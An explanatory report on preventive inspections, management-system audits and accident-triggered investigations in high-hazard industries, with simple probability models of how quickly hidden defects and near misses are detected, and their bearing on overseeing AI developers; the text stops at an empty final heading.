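# Preventive audits and accident-triggered inspections in high-hazard industries, and their use for AI developers

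## Inspections, audits and investigations in high-hazard industries

A high-hazard industry is one in which accidents are rare but a single one can kill many people or cause very large damage. Nuclear power, chemical manufacturing, offshore oil and gas, aviation and mining are examples. Governments regulate safety in these industries, and much of that work is inspecting equipment, records and what people do on an ordinary shift. Some inspections are scheduled, and others start only after an accident. Governments now face a similar choice about the companies that train the most capable AI models, and they can learn from several decades of practice in the older industries.

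The choice is hard because severe accidents are rare. Between 2006 and 2015, US pipelines averaged 280 failures a year that were serious enough that companies had to report them, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by a committee of the US National Academies. Most were slow leaks. About 33 a year killed someone or put someone in hospital. One of them, the rupture of a corroded gas main in Allentown, Pennsylvania, in 2011, killed five people and damaged 50 buildings. Even if the number of leaks falls, a regulator can still know rather little about the odds of another accident like the one in Allentown.

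People use "inspection", "audit" and "investigation" loosely, but we can distinguish them by what someone is trying to find out. An inspection checks whether a plant or practice is in order now, for example whether the right valve is in place and opens. An audit checks whether the company's own system of control works. An auditor might ask who decides which valves need testing, how they would find out that one had dropped off the list, and whether the night shift does what the manual says. An investigation starts from something that has already gone wrong and works backwards to the reasons.

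Official usage is less consistent. The *Guiding Principles for Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response* (2023), published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich industrial countries, distinguishes inspections from audits mainly by who does them, with authorities inspecting and companies auditing. But under these principles, inspectors also check whether a company's management system functions, which is an auditor's job.

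An auditor examines the safety management system, which is the documented set of duties, procedures and checks a company uses to control its own hazards. The OECD version covers, among other things, who is responsible for what and how the company identifies hazards, controls changes to the plant, prepares for emergencies and learns from its own accidents. It also includes periodic audits of the system itself, so an outside auditor has to check those audits too. A management-system audit is a structured check of both whether the system is adequate and whether people follow it, since a company can ignore a good procedure or follow a bad one.

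### A stuck relief valve

In a hypothetical chemical plant, an automatic controller keeps the pressure down in a heated tank. If the controller fails, a relief valve should open and let the gas out safely. If the valve fails too, an operator watching the gauge can cut the heat. In March, deposits jam the valve shut, but the tank runs normally for months because the valve is needed only if the controller fails. The jammed valve is a latent failure, which is a defect in equipment, procedure or management that has no visible effect until something else goes wrong.

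In August the controller fails and the pressure climbs. The valve stays shut, but an alert operator cuts the heat, and production resumes within the hour. One night in November the controller fails again while the operator is busy with an alarm elsewhere, and the tank bursts.

Several people could have found the faulty valve before November. An inspector who tested it in April would have found the fault, but checking only that the plant had the right type of valve would not have revealed it. An auditor could have found the problem without touching the valve, by noticing that nobody copied it onto the new maintenance list when the company rebuilt the tank two years earlier. That omission was also a latent failure, and it came before the valve's. The best clue came in August, when the valve stayed shut, but the company thanked the operator without asking why. An investigator who arrives after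 the explosion may well discover the valve, the list and the August episode, but by then the findings can help only other plants.

*Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the National Academy of Engineering's record of a workshop with people from aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and health care, points out that the damage from an accident can make it hard to establish what happened. People who know the outcome also tend to believe that anyone watching beforehand should have foreseen it.

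The August episode was a precursor, an event or condition that would have led to a serious accident if one or more further safeguards had failed. Strictly speaking, the jammed valve was also a precursor from March onwards. The National Academy of Engineering suggests treating a near miss as a particularly severe kind of precursor, in which an almost complete sequence of events stops one step short of an accident. By this definition, only the August episode was a near miss.

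Industries differ in how severe an event must be to count as a precursor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reserves the word for events above a set level of severity. Such a threshold might be the complete failure of a safety system, or a calculated probability that the event would have led to an accident. Other organisations collect reports of much smaller defects and sort them afterwards. If the threshold is high, staff may not report a dangerous event of a type that nobody had foreseen, but a low threshold produces a large number of reports, most of them false alarms, and people stop trusting the system. The National Academy of Engineering committee added that for new or immature technologies it may be impossible to specify in advance exactly what people should report.

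### What sets off a look, and who does the looking

A trigger is whatever sets off an inspection or audit. The simplest trigger is the calendar. US law requires the offshore oil regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, to schedule an inspection of every facility on the outer continental shelf each year and to make unannounced visits (National Academies, *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program*, 2021). Here, a scheduled inspection means one that government inspectors carry out whether or not anything has gone wrong.

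The second trigger is a change at the plant, which a fixed date does not take into account. The OECD traces a large share of past chemical accidents to changes whose effect on risk nobody had properly analysed, including those at Flixborough in England in 1974 and BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. When a company modifies a process, it should revisit its hazard analysis, and if the modification is major, it should notify the authorities as it would for a new plant. Organisational changes such as new owners, outsourced maintenance and altered shift patterns also count, and a series of minor changes can add up to a major one without anyone having decided to make it.

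A regulator with more plants than inspectors can also rank the plants by how dangerous they are and how well their operators have behaved, and use the ranking to choose where to inspect next. Or it can act on near misses, which can give warning of an accident (the August episode came three months before the explosion), but it usually relies on the company to report them. Complaints and tips prompt visits too, and are most like near-miss reports because they can reveal a problem before it has done much harm. The last type, an incident-triggered inspection, is an examination by or for a regulator that begins because an accident or reportable event has occurred.

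The company, the regulator or a third party may carry out an inspection or audit. The company knows its own plant best. The regulator can demand entry and impose penalties but is always short of staff. When the Transportation Research Board committee studied the US offshore regulator, it had roughly 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. They made over 20,000 inspections a year, working from a checklist and often visiting several facilities in a day. Third parties can make up for the shortage. The OECD accepts that authorities may delegate inspections to them, provided the authority keeps the legal responsibility and watches for conflicts of interest, above all where the same firm sells both consulting and inspection.

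Real regimes combine these triggers and examiners in various ways. The table gives some main features of four regimes, using information from the National Academies for the US offshore industry, the Transportation Research Board for nuclear power and the North Sea, and the OECD for chemicals. The chemicals entries are recommendations to governments and companies.

| Regime | What sets off a look | Who looks |
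|---|---|---|
| US offshore oil and gas (about 2020) | Calendar: yearly inspection, and a management-system audit every three years. Accident: investigation | Regulator inspects and investigates; an accredited third party audits |
| US nuclear power plants (2018) | Constant presence on site. Risk score: inspection findings help decide whether further inspections follow | Regulator, with at least two inspectors posted at each plant, also using data from the company |
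| North Sea offshore oil and gas (2018) | Start of operations, then periodic review. Near misses: Norway analyses reports of gas leaks, fires and lost well control to see where more attention is due | Regulator reviews plans that the company has written, and visits |
| Chemical plants, OECD principles (2023) | Calendar, change, risk score, near miss and accident | Company audits itself; regulator inspects; third parties may do either |

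All of these regimes include some preventive work, and a regulator that inspects every year still investigates accidents. Preventive and accident-triggered regimes therefore differ in emphasis, which affects how they allocate staff and money and how much the regulator knows about a plant before an accident.

### Prescriptive rules and management-based rules

What there is to inspect depends on what the law requires. The Transportation Research Board committee found the standard labels for rules confusing and replaced them. It classified rules by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they address one contributor to the danger or the whole problem. This gives four types of rule, and the tank can illustrate each.

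A prescriptive rule requires a particular safeguard, such as a certain type of relief valve, tested every twelve months. A second type of rule requires a particular result, such as a tank that survives a given pressure, and leaves the engineering to the company. A management-based rule is broader. It requires the company to identify everything that could burst its tanks, choose safeguards, record who maintains them, and check that the maintenance is done. A fourth type penalizes the company if a tank bursts but lets it decide how to prevent that, as liability for oil spills does. Regulators often call management-based rules "performance-based", which the committee rightly thought misleading, because a company can comply fully without showing that anything has become safer.

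Regulators adopt management-based rules mostly because they cannot write enough prescriptive ones. A prescriptive rule works where the hazard is familiar and the plants are alike. Deepwater and shallow-water platforms have less in common, technology changes faster than regulations do, and the worst accidents tend to come from several small things combining in a way peculiar to one site. The company is better placed than any official to know about such combinations. In both industries that the committee studied closely, pipelines and offshore oil and gas, regulators kept their prescriptive rules and added management-based ones to cover the remaining risks. Small gas utilities complained that they had no staff for risk analysis and would rather have clear instructions.

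The evidence that management-based rules prevent catastrophes is thin. The committee knew of only one study that could support a causal claim about such rules, and it concerned pollution. In 2007, Lori Bennear compared more than 30,000 US manufacturing plants and estimated that those in states with management-based pollution rules had cut toxic emissions by about 30 percent relative to plants elsewhere. After six years, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Norway's offshore regulator calculates from its precursor data that the likelihood of a major accident fell by about half over a decade. The estimate may be right, but major accidents are too rare to confirm it, and nobody can say how much of the fall the rules caused.

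Management-based rules also make audits necessary. An inspector can verify compliance with a prescriptive rule by looking at a valve and the date of its last test, but can't tell that way whether a company has understood its own hazards. A company might write a vague plan that commits it to very little, or a good one that becomes a formality after the second year. If regulators harshly punish companies for missing their own targets, they can make this worse, because companies will set easier targets. So someone has to read the plan, judge whether it is good, and visit the site to see whether people follow it. The visit still includes checking equipment, so an audit adds to physical inspection rather than replacing it.

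This takes time and a different sort of inspector. US pipeline inspections come in a short and a long version. For local gas networks, state inspectors use an 11-page form with about 50 questions, mostly yes or no, such as whether the written procedures contain a method for ranking risks. For long-distance gas lines, federal auditors have a 132-page manual, and they interview staff and go through records to judge whether, for instance, the operator revised its risk assessment when conditions on the line changed. The Transportation Research Board committee did not claim to know that the long version works better. The short one seems unlikely, though, to catch a plan that is complete on paper and ignored in the field. Canada's pipeline regulator reported that, with the staff it had, an audit of one operator's management systems could take nearly a year.

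A government could try to avoid that expense by punishing companies only after they cause harm, and the threat does make some companies careful. But managers may not believe that an accident will happen to them, and bankruptcy limits what a company can lose. The committee therefore doubted that liability would always be enough, and thought it could be unacceptable as the only control where the harm may be catastrophic. A regulator that visits only after accidents may also come too late. At the invented plant, it would have arrived in November, eight months after the valve jammed and more than two years after the valve went missing from the list. This raises the question of whether such a regulator can find the failures that come before a catastrophe and, if it can't, who should look earlier and at what.

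## The arithmetic of detecting hidden failures before an accident

A regulator that waits for accidents can judge a plant only by its accident-free record until one happens. Simple probability shows how little that record reveals about a hidden defect, and how much sooner a test, an audit or a near-miss report would find it. Real plants are more complicated than the formulas assume, so the results are more useful for comparing detection methods than for predicting accidents at any one site.

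### What an accident-free record proves

Suppose a group of sites has run for n site-years without an accident (ten sites running for three years make 30 site-years). If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of μ per site-year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μn). At μ = 3/n, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. Any higher rate would have produced at least one accident more than 95 percent of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the rate.

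The rule comes from medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a particular serious complication in surgery and might think the risk was zero. They advised using it only for more than 30 cases.

For rare accidents, the rule requires an impractically long record. In *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, Callan (1997) told the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that their staff use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Showing from the record alone that the rate is below this would take about 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International counts 95 reactors under the Commission's oversight, so this would take about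 316 years, and the companies would have replaced the reactors long before then.

A single plant's accident record provides almost no evidence of how safe it is. A plant with an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 a year has a 99.8 percent chance of going 20 years without an accident, and a plant ten times as dangerous has a 98 percent chance. Pooling the records of many plants gives a better estimate of the average accident rate but can hide a dangerous plant. If 94 of 95 reactors had no risk of an accident and the other had a 1 in 100 chance every year, the fleet's average would be about 1 in 9,500 per reactor per year, close to the benchmark.

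The bound is also easy to misread, because the true rate may be far below it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends that analysts use everything else they know about the risk, because deliberately conservative figures can lead to bad decisions later. This objection is fair, since nobody judges a reactor's safety only by the fact that it has had no meltdown, but it means that most of the confidence has to come from the other evidence.

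Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how long a program must run without failing to justify confidence in its reliability. An observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for the same time again before its first failure. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the scale required of critical aircraft systems, the observer would need to have already watched the program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. Someone who needs a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe, before testing starts, that the program will run that long.

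Aviation builds confidence in an aircraft type in stages, because flight tests can't support a prediction about its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that flight tests and assurance work on the design can together support a prediction about the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they support a prediction about the next six months, with more aircraft. This reasoning requires that the aircraft stay much the same from one period to the next and that each success provide new evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if tests may be correlated, an assessor needs further evidence to rule out bad reasons for the absence of failures, and that without it, more testing may be futile.

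The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers evaluators who send a model a set of prompts and see no harmful response. If an unsafe model would respond harmfully once in 100 prompts, requiring 299 clean results keeps the chance of wrongly passing it below 5 percent, in line with the rule of three. But if the evaluators start with even odds that a model responds harmfully once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, 520 clean results still leave a 44 percent chance that they have the worse model.

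Kaur also describes a better test, a procedure that draws out the harm 90 percent of the time from a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time from a safe one. A single run gives as much evidence as roughly 4,400 of those prompts. These rates are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to a chemical plant, where testing the relief valve reveals far more than noting that the tank hasn't burst.

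### A safeguard that fails unnoticed

Take the valve on the invented tank, and ignore the operator for now, so that the valve is the last safeguard. Three quantities matter:

- λ is the number of times a year, on average, that a working valve fails without anyone noticing.
- D is the number of demands a year, meaning occasions when the plant needs the valve to open.
- T is the number of years between tests.

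For now, we assume that every test finds any failure and that the company immediately repairs the valve to good condition.

A failure is about equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval, T/2. With λ failures a year, the valve is out of action for a fraction λT/2 of the time. Demands occur D times a year whether or not the valve works, and each one that occurs while it is jammed causes an accident, so the accident rate is about DλT/2 a year. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on safety equipment, gives the exact fraction of time out of action as 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), which is very close to λT/2 when λT is small.

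If nobody tests the valve, only a demand can reveal the failure. The valve works for 1/λ years on average, then stays jammed for an average of 1/D years until a demand arrives and the tank bursts. If the company rebuilds the tank with a working valve each time, there is one accident every 1/λ + 1/D years on average, or λD/(λ+D) accidents a year.

Suppose the valve fails once in 50 years (λ = 0.02) and the plant needs it once in 20 years (D = 0.05).

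| Tests | Average time a failure would last if no demand came first | Accidents per year | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 6 months | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Every three years | 18 months | 0.0015 | 670 years |
| Never | No limit; a demand comes after 20 years on average | 0.0143 | 70 years |

An industry with 100 such tanks would have an accident about every 20 years if it tested them annually, and more than one a year if it never tested them. The bottom row applies if the company and the regulator both inspect only after accidents. Testing every three years allows three times as many accidents as testing every year, but it still prevents about nine-tenths of the accidents that would happen without tests.

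The short formula holds only when a demand between two tests is unlikely. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives a rule of thumb in its *Partial Proof Testing Example*: D multiplied by T should be far below 1. With tests every 30 years, the formula gives 0.015 accidents a year, which can't be right because it is higher than the rate with no tests at all. The formula wrongly counts a valve as jammed until the next test even if an accident has already exposed the fault. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* gives a single expression that works however likely a demand is between tests. Under the same assumptions, an exact calculation gives about 0.0083 accidents a year for tests every 30 years and 0.0014 for tests every three years, so the short formula is only slightly too high at the intervals companies might realistically choose.

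Most of these tests will find nothing. The valve in the example passes about 49 of every 50 annual tests. Lundteigen and Rausand take a more reliable component, also tested once a year, and calculate that a test would first find it broken after about 56 years. At an installation with 25 of these components, a test would find a failure about every two years. After decades of clean results, a manager looking at one component might conclude that the tests were a waste of money. The results would also look much the same if the technician had signed the form without testing anything.

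### Audits that miss the defect

Tests rarely find every possible failure, even in valves. To be sure of finding them all, engineers would have to test equipment under real emergency conditions. *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?* (Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2011) gives the example of gas detectors, which nobody wants to test by filling a work area with flammable gas. Companies therefore test what they safely can.

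HSE illustrates the effect with a shutdown valve that can fail in several ways, at a total rate of 0.016 a year. The plant shuts down for a full test every four years, so the valve is out of action about 3.2 percent of the time. A partial test every three months, which moves the valve without closing it fully, catches some of the failures and cuts that time to about 1.5 percent. Even hourly partial tests would get it no lower than 1.4 percent, because the other failures would still go undetected until the four-year shutdown. HSE made up the failure rates for illustration, but the limit exists whatever the rates are.

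Audits have a further problem, which is that the auditor may look at the right thing and not see what is wrong. Call the detection probability s, the chance that one audit finds a defect that is present. The first audit comes T/2 years after the defect appears, on average. Each audit that misses it adds another T years, and the average number of misses before a success is 1/s − 1. If nothing else reveals the defect, it therefore survives for an average of

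T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2) years.

With s = 1 this is half the interval, as before. With s = 0.3 and annual audits, it is 2.8 years, the same as with a perfect audit every five years and eight months. For the valve in the table, annual tests with s = 0.3 would allow roughly five times as many accidents as perfect annual tests. A regulator choosing between more visits and better ones should work out how each would change s and T before assuming that frequency matters most.

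Experiments provide some evidence on s for physical inspection. In *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) imitated a highway bridge by hanging steel sections from a frame, and asked 30 trained inspectors to find known cracks in the steel. The first 11 began by looking from the ground, as in a routine inspection, and found 4 percent of the cracks on average. The same 11 then went up in a lift to examine bare weathering steel at close range, and found 11 percent. Six of them found no cracks in it. On painted steel, the best of the 30 found 60 of the 70 cracks.

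The set-up partly explains these results. The inspectors couldn't see some of the cracks from the ground, and rust gradually covered the ones in the bare steel, which would happen less on a bridge that flexes under traffic. Even so, s clearly depends heavily on what inspectors look at and how closely, and 0.3 is not an especially pessimistic guess. A gap in a maintenance list may be easier or harder to spot than a crack, and the inspector must also recognise that the gap matters. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that nuclear inspection staff use professional judgement to decide whether a concern counts as a finding. An inspector who notices 60 percent of defects and takes half of those seriously has an s of 0.3.

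Repeating an audit makes it more likely that a defect will be found, provided the audits' chances of finding it are independent. If each annual audit has a 30 percent chance, the probability that the defect remains undetected is 17 percent after five audits (0.7 to the fifth power) and under 3 percent after ten.

This calculation goes badly wrong if some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose that every auditor can see the same 30 percent of defects and none can see the rest. Each auditor still finds 30 percent on average, so s is unchanged. But the first audit finds everything that auditors can find, and the other 70 percent of defects survive however many audits follow. The formula for survival time no longer applies to them, because they last until something other than an audit reveals them. Corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio went unrecognised for years in a similar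 way.

Less extreme differences matter too. If half of all defects have a 55 percent chance of detection at each annual audit and half have a 5 percent chance, the average s is still 0.3. The easy half last 1.3 years on average and the hard half 19.5 years, so the overall average is 10.4 years, compared with 2.8 years if every defect had a 30 percent chance. Using a single s, estimated from how many defects auditors usually find, would therefore greatly underestimate how long the defects they usually miss will last.

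Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs safer by having separate teams write several versions. Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions developed independently still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extended the idea to methods for finding faults, where repeating the same procedure does not provide an independent check. Physical equipment has a similar problem. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a system of three sensors that works as long as two do, and assume that 10 percent of sensor failures have a common cause that disables all three. Those shared failures account for about 87 percent of the time that the system is not working.

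A second audit therefore helps more if it uses a different method from the first. If two auditors each find half of all defects, and what one finds is independent of what the other finds, they will find 75 percent between them. If each finds the half that the other misses, they will find everything. Real auditors won't divide the work so neatly, but someone who opens valves and someone who reads maintenance lists are more likely to catch each other's misses than two people with the same checklist.

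The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, reviewed the 2012 near misses at US nuclear plants and found that many involved problems that had existed for years, sometimes decades, even though the plants' own tests and inspections were supposed to find them. It wanted the regulator to ask, after each near miss, whether the regulator's routine inspections could have caught the problem sooner. We can't estimate s from these near misses alone, because they would not include defects that inspectors had already found and fixed. But they suggest that a long history of inspections is weak evidence against a defect those inspections were unlikely to find.

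### How long a defect is visible

The jammed valve did no harm until the plant needed it. Other defects get worse on their own, such as a pipe that corrodes until it bursts, so an inspector has limited time to find them. If a defect is visible for h years before it causes a failure, and perfect inspections take place every T years, the probability of catching it in time is h/T when h is less than T. This assumes that the defect is equally likely to become visible at any point between two inspections. When h is T or more, an inspection will always catch it in time. Annual inspections have a 25 percent chance of catching a defect that is visible for three months before it causes a failure.

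Maintenance researchers call h the delay time. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* traces the idea to Christer's 1976 work on building maintenance. *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) extended it to industrial plant. Wang reports that the case studies did not support the assumption of perfect inspection. If an inspection detects a visible defect with probability s, and h is below T, the chance of catching the defect falls to sh/T.

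The delay time depends partly on who is looking. In Wang's example, the bracket holding up a car's exhaust rusts through. The driver, who never looks under the car, gets almost no warning, while a mechanic could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. If the bolts are the problem instead, the driver may feel the loose exhaust shaking for days.

Wang also describes a hospital that checked its infusion pumps every six months. From the records of 105 pumps of one type, researchers estimated that a typical defect was detectable for about 57 days before the pump failed, though this period varied widely. Allowing for that variation, perfect checks would catch roughly three in ten defects before failure if done every six months, and nearly eight in ten if done monthly. The researchers recommended an interval of about 30 days after weighing the cost of checks against the cost of failures, but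 they were unsure what a failure cost, and a different estimate would have changed the interval.

One reason to audit management as well as equipment is that management mistakes often exist for longer than the faults they cause. At the invented plant, the valve jammed eight months before the explosion, so a perfect annual test had a two in three chance of falling in time. The gap in the maintenance list existed for more than two years, long enough for at least two annual audits. If each audit had an independent 30 percent chance of noticing the gap, two audits had a 51 percent chance. A valve test with the same 30 percent chance of noticing the jam would have had only a 20 percent chance of catching it before the explosion. The extra time can make up for management mistakes being harder to see, but it doesn't help an auditor who cannot recognize that kind of mistake.

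### Near misses as warnings

A plant can also get a warning without anyone inspecting it. Suppose there are k precursors for every accident, and that staff report a share r of them. Reported precursors then arrive rk times as often as accidents. Out of every rk + 1 events that are either reported precursors or accidents, rk are reported precursors, so the chance that at least one of them comes before the first accident is

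rk/(rk + 1).

With ten precursors per accident and full reporting, the chance that a reported precursor comes before the accident is 10/11, or 91 percent. If staff report half of the precursors, it is 83 percent, and if they report a tenth, it is 50 percent. A tenth is still one reported precursor per accident on average, but the reports arrive irregularly, so the accident comes first half the time.

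Only the product of r and k matters here, so a regulator can improve its chances by getting people to report more or by counting milder events as precursors. Counting milder events nominally raises k, but it also brings the false alarms that the National Academy of Engineering warned about. The US nuclear regulator has a programme that searches operating records for precursors, so it relies less on people recognising them and choosing to report them.

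For AI, r is unknown. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's annual AI Index, which recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls such figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires them to report only incidents above high thresholds. The 55 percent increase could reflect more incidents, more reporting or both. Many of these incidents were themselves harmful, and nobody knows how many are precursors to something worse.

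The formula assumes that events are independent, that their rates stay constant and that precursors have the same causes as accidents, but each assumption can fail. After a plant changes its process, its old precursor rate may no longer apply, and an accident may happen before a new rate can be estimated. A fault in software used at many sites can produce several events at once, and counting them as separate warnings would overstate how much people had learned from them. If one in five accidents has a cause that produces no precursors, even perfect reporting can give relevant warning of at most four in five.

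A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. If staff report everything but the company follows up only one report in ten, the chance of a useful warning before the first accident is again 50 percent. At the invented plant, the August near miss served as an unplanned test of the valve, but the company ignored the result. Jin and colleagues consider when companies could count ordinary demands on safety equipment as tests, and they require a thorough inspection after each demand. A response that looks successful can still hide a fault. For example, if an alarm sounds when two out of three gas detectors detect a leak, it can sound even if the third is broken.

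We now add the operator back, keep the earlier rates, and suppose that the operator saves the tank ten times out of eleven when the valve fails to open, so k = 10. If the company never tests the valve and ignores every near miss, there are about 0.0037 accidents a year. If staff report a tenth of the near misses and the company repairs the valve after each report, the rate falls to 0.0031, and if they report all of them, it falls to 0.0013. Perfect annual tests would reduce the rate to about 0.00005, even if the company ignored every near miss. Where a good test exists, regular testing prevents far more accidents than waiting for near misses. Near-miss reports are more valuable for hazards that nobody yet knows how to test for, because staff can report an event that no checklist anticipated.

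## Inspection that begins after an accident

Governments do much of their safety work after something has gone wrong, although testing equipment regularly prevents far more accidents. Four US federal agencies do this kind of work after accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law. The Chemical Safety Board and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigate accidents in chemical plants and in transport, but are not regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission carries out routine inspections and also sends special teams to reactors after unusual events.

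### From the first call to the final report

An agency can respond only to events it hears about, so the law requires companies to report them.

| Agency | What a company must report | What the agency can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA | A death within 8 hours; a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours | Fine the company and require it to correct violations |
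| Chemical Safety Board | Within 8 hours, a chemical release that kills or seriously injures someone or does at least $1 million of property damage | Publish a report and recommend changes |
| NTSB (aviation) | Immediately, an accident or a listed incident such as a fire in flight | Publish a report and recommend changes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A declared emergency within an hour; other listed events mostly within four or eight hours | Fine the company, order changes or shut the reactor |

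The reporting threshold largely determines how late the agency arrives. At the invented chemical plant, the August near miss hurt nobody and released nothing, so the company would not have had to tell OSHA or the Chemical Safety Board. A reactor operator who finds that a whole safety system could not have worked must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within eight hours, even if the system was not needed that day. As the precursor formula showed, a lower threshold makes an early warning more likely. Legislators face the same choice of threshold when they decide which AI incidents developers must report.

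Some companies don't report their accidents. OSHA began requiring reports of all severe injuries in 2015 and received 10,388 in the first year. David Michaels, then head of the agency, wrote in a 2016 evaluation that perhaps half or more of such injuries were still going unreported.

The agency then decides whether to send inspectors. OSHA gives deaths high priority, but in more than half of those first-year injury cases it asked the employer to investigate and report back. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its decision partly on the estimated probability that the event would lead to reactor core damage, given what had already failed. A probability of around one in a million can justify a special inspection by a few people. At around one in a thousand, the Commission considers sending its largest kind of team, whose leaders come from outside the regional office that oversees the plant.

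On site, investigators can inspect equipment, interview staff and demand documents. They need to move quickly, because companies clean up and witnesses forget. The NTSB also asks the airline and the manufacturer to lend it engineers, because these firms know the aircraft best, even though they have a stake in the findings. It keeps their lawyers and insurers out of the working groups. Congress has barred litigants from using either board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, which makes cooperation less risky. A company facing OSHA has more reason to be guarded, because the findings can lead to fines and occasionally to prosecution.

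The agencies also look for different things. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, explains in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026) that OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mainly determine whether a company broke existing rules. The Chemical Safety Board can also examine causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers or a change of management.

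A recent case shows how detailed these investigations can be. On 22 April 2026, a release of hydrogen sulfide killed two workers at Catalyst Refiners in Institute, West Virginia. The company was closing down its refining operations, and employees were disposing of leftover chemicals through a wastewater tank. According to Chemical Processing's *CSB Flags Decommissioning Hazards After Fatal West Virginia H₂S Release*, the Board found that the site had no written procedure for this. It had four full-face respirators, none with a filter for that kind of gas, and workers told investigators that they no longer had to wear respirators once decommissioning began. The Board is also examining how the company analysed the hazards of closing down and what its corporate managers did to oversee the work, whereas an enforcement agency might stop at the missing equipment.

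What happens after an inspection depends on the agency's powers. OSHA has six months from a violation to issue a citation, which the company can contest. The Chemical Safety Board has no such deadline and can't compel companies to follow its recommendations. Didion Milling carried out all nine recommendations the Board made after a 2017 dust explosion at its Wisconsin plant. In 2021, an explosion at Yenkin-Majestic's resin plant in Ohio killed a worker. The company has never given a substantive answer to the five recommendations it received in 2023, according to Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion*. It pleaded guilty to federal charges in September 2026 and then ignored another letter from the Board.

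### The Chemical Safety Board in 2026

The Board has fewer than 50 employees, and the White House wants to close it, saying it duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA. Congress has so far refused. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports that in January lawmakers approved $14 million for fiscal 2026. Safety+Health also reported that the administration then made its sixth attempt since 2017 to end the funding, and that a House subcommittee proposed cutting it to about $8.2 million.

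On 26 May 2026, a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and killed 11 people. About a week later, the full House committee approved $14 million for the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board for fiscal 2027, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The funding still needed approval from both chambers and the president. Over the summer, the House and Senate passed different stopgap bills in case full-year budgets were late, one running to 4 December and the other to 11 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*. The Board was still investigating and issuing reports in the meantime, but it needs to employ trained investigators before an accident happens, and it has to defend that expense every year.

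### The case for waiting

Federal OSHA has so few inspectors that it would need more than 180 years to visit every workplace in its jurisdiction once, according to a 2025 calculation by the AFL-CIO, a federation of US trade unions. Inspecting them in turn at that rate would uncover very little, so it can make sense to send inspectors where something has already gone wrong.

A past accident is some evidence of where to inspect. EPA's Risk Management Program covers about 11,500 sites that hold large quantities of listed toxic or flammable chemicals. Of the 801 sites that had a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, 35 percent had another within ten years, according to EPA's February 2026 proposal to change the program. From 2014 to 2023, 757 sites had at least one such accident, about 6 percent of the roughly 12,000 registered at any one time. So a site that has had an accident seems to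 be five or six times as likely as an average site to have one in the following decade. Part of that gap is probably because big, complicated plants have more accidents anyway, but that is also a reason to inspect them.

An investigator also has better evidence than an auditor. Any large plant has many weaknesses, and an auditor has to judge which of them could combine to cause a disaster. After an accident, an investigator can trace a combination that did cause one. The findings can also extend well beyond the accident site. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB's investigation covered the factory and its federal oversight, even though nobody had died.

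The prospect of punishment can make companies careful even when no inspector visits them. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studied OSHA's practice of issuing press releases about companies with large fines. OSHA used a cut-off for the size of the fine, so Johnson could compare cases just above and just below it. Other workplaces nearby improved after a press release, and OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement in compliance. Many of the fines had nothing to do with an accident, and finding the violations still took inspections, but the result is good evidence that companies respond to what happens to their neighbours.

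### When liability works, and when it doesn't

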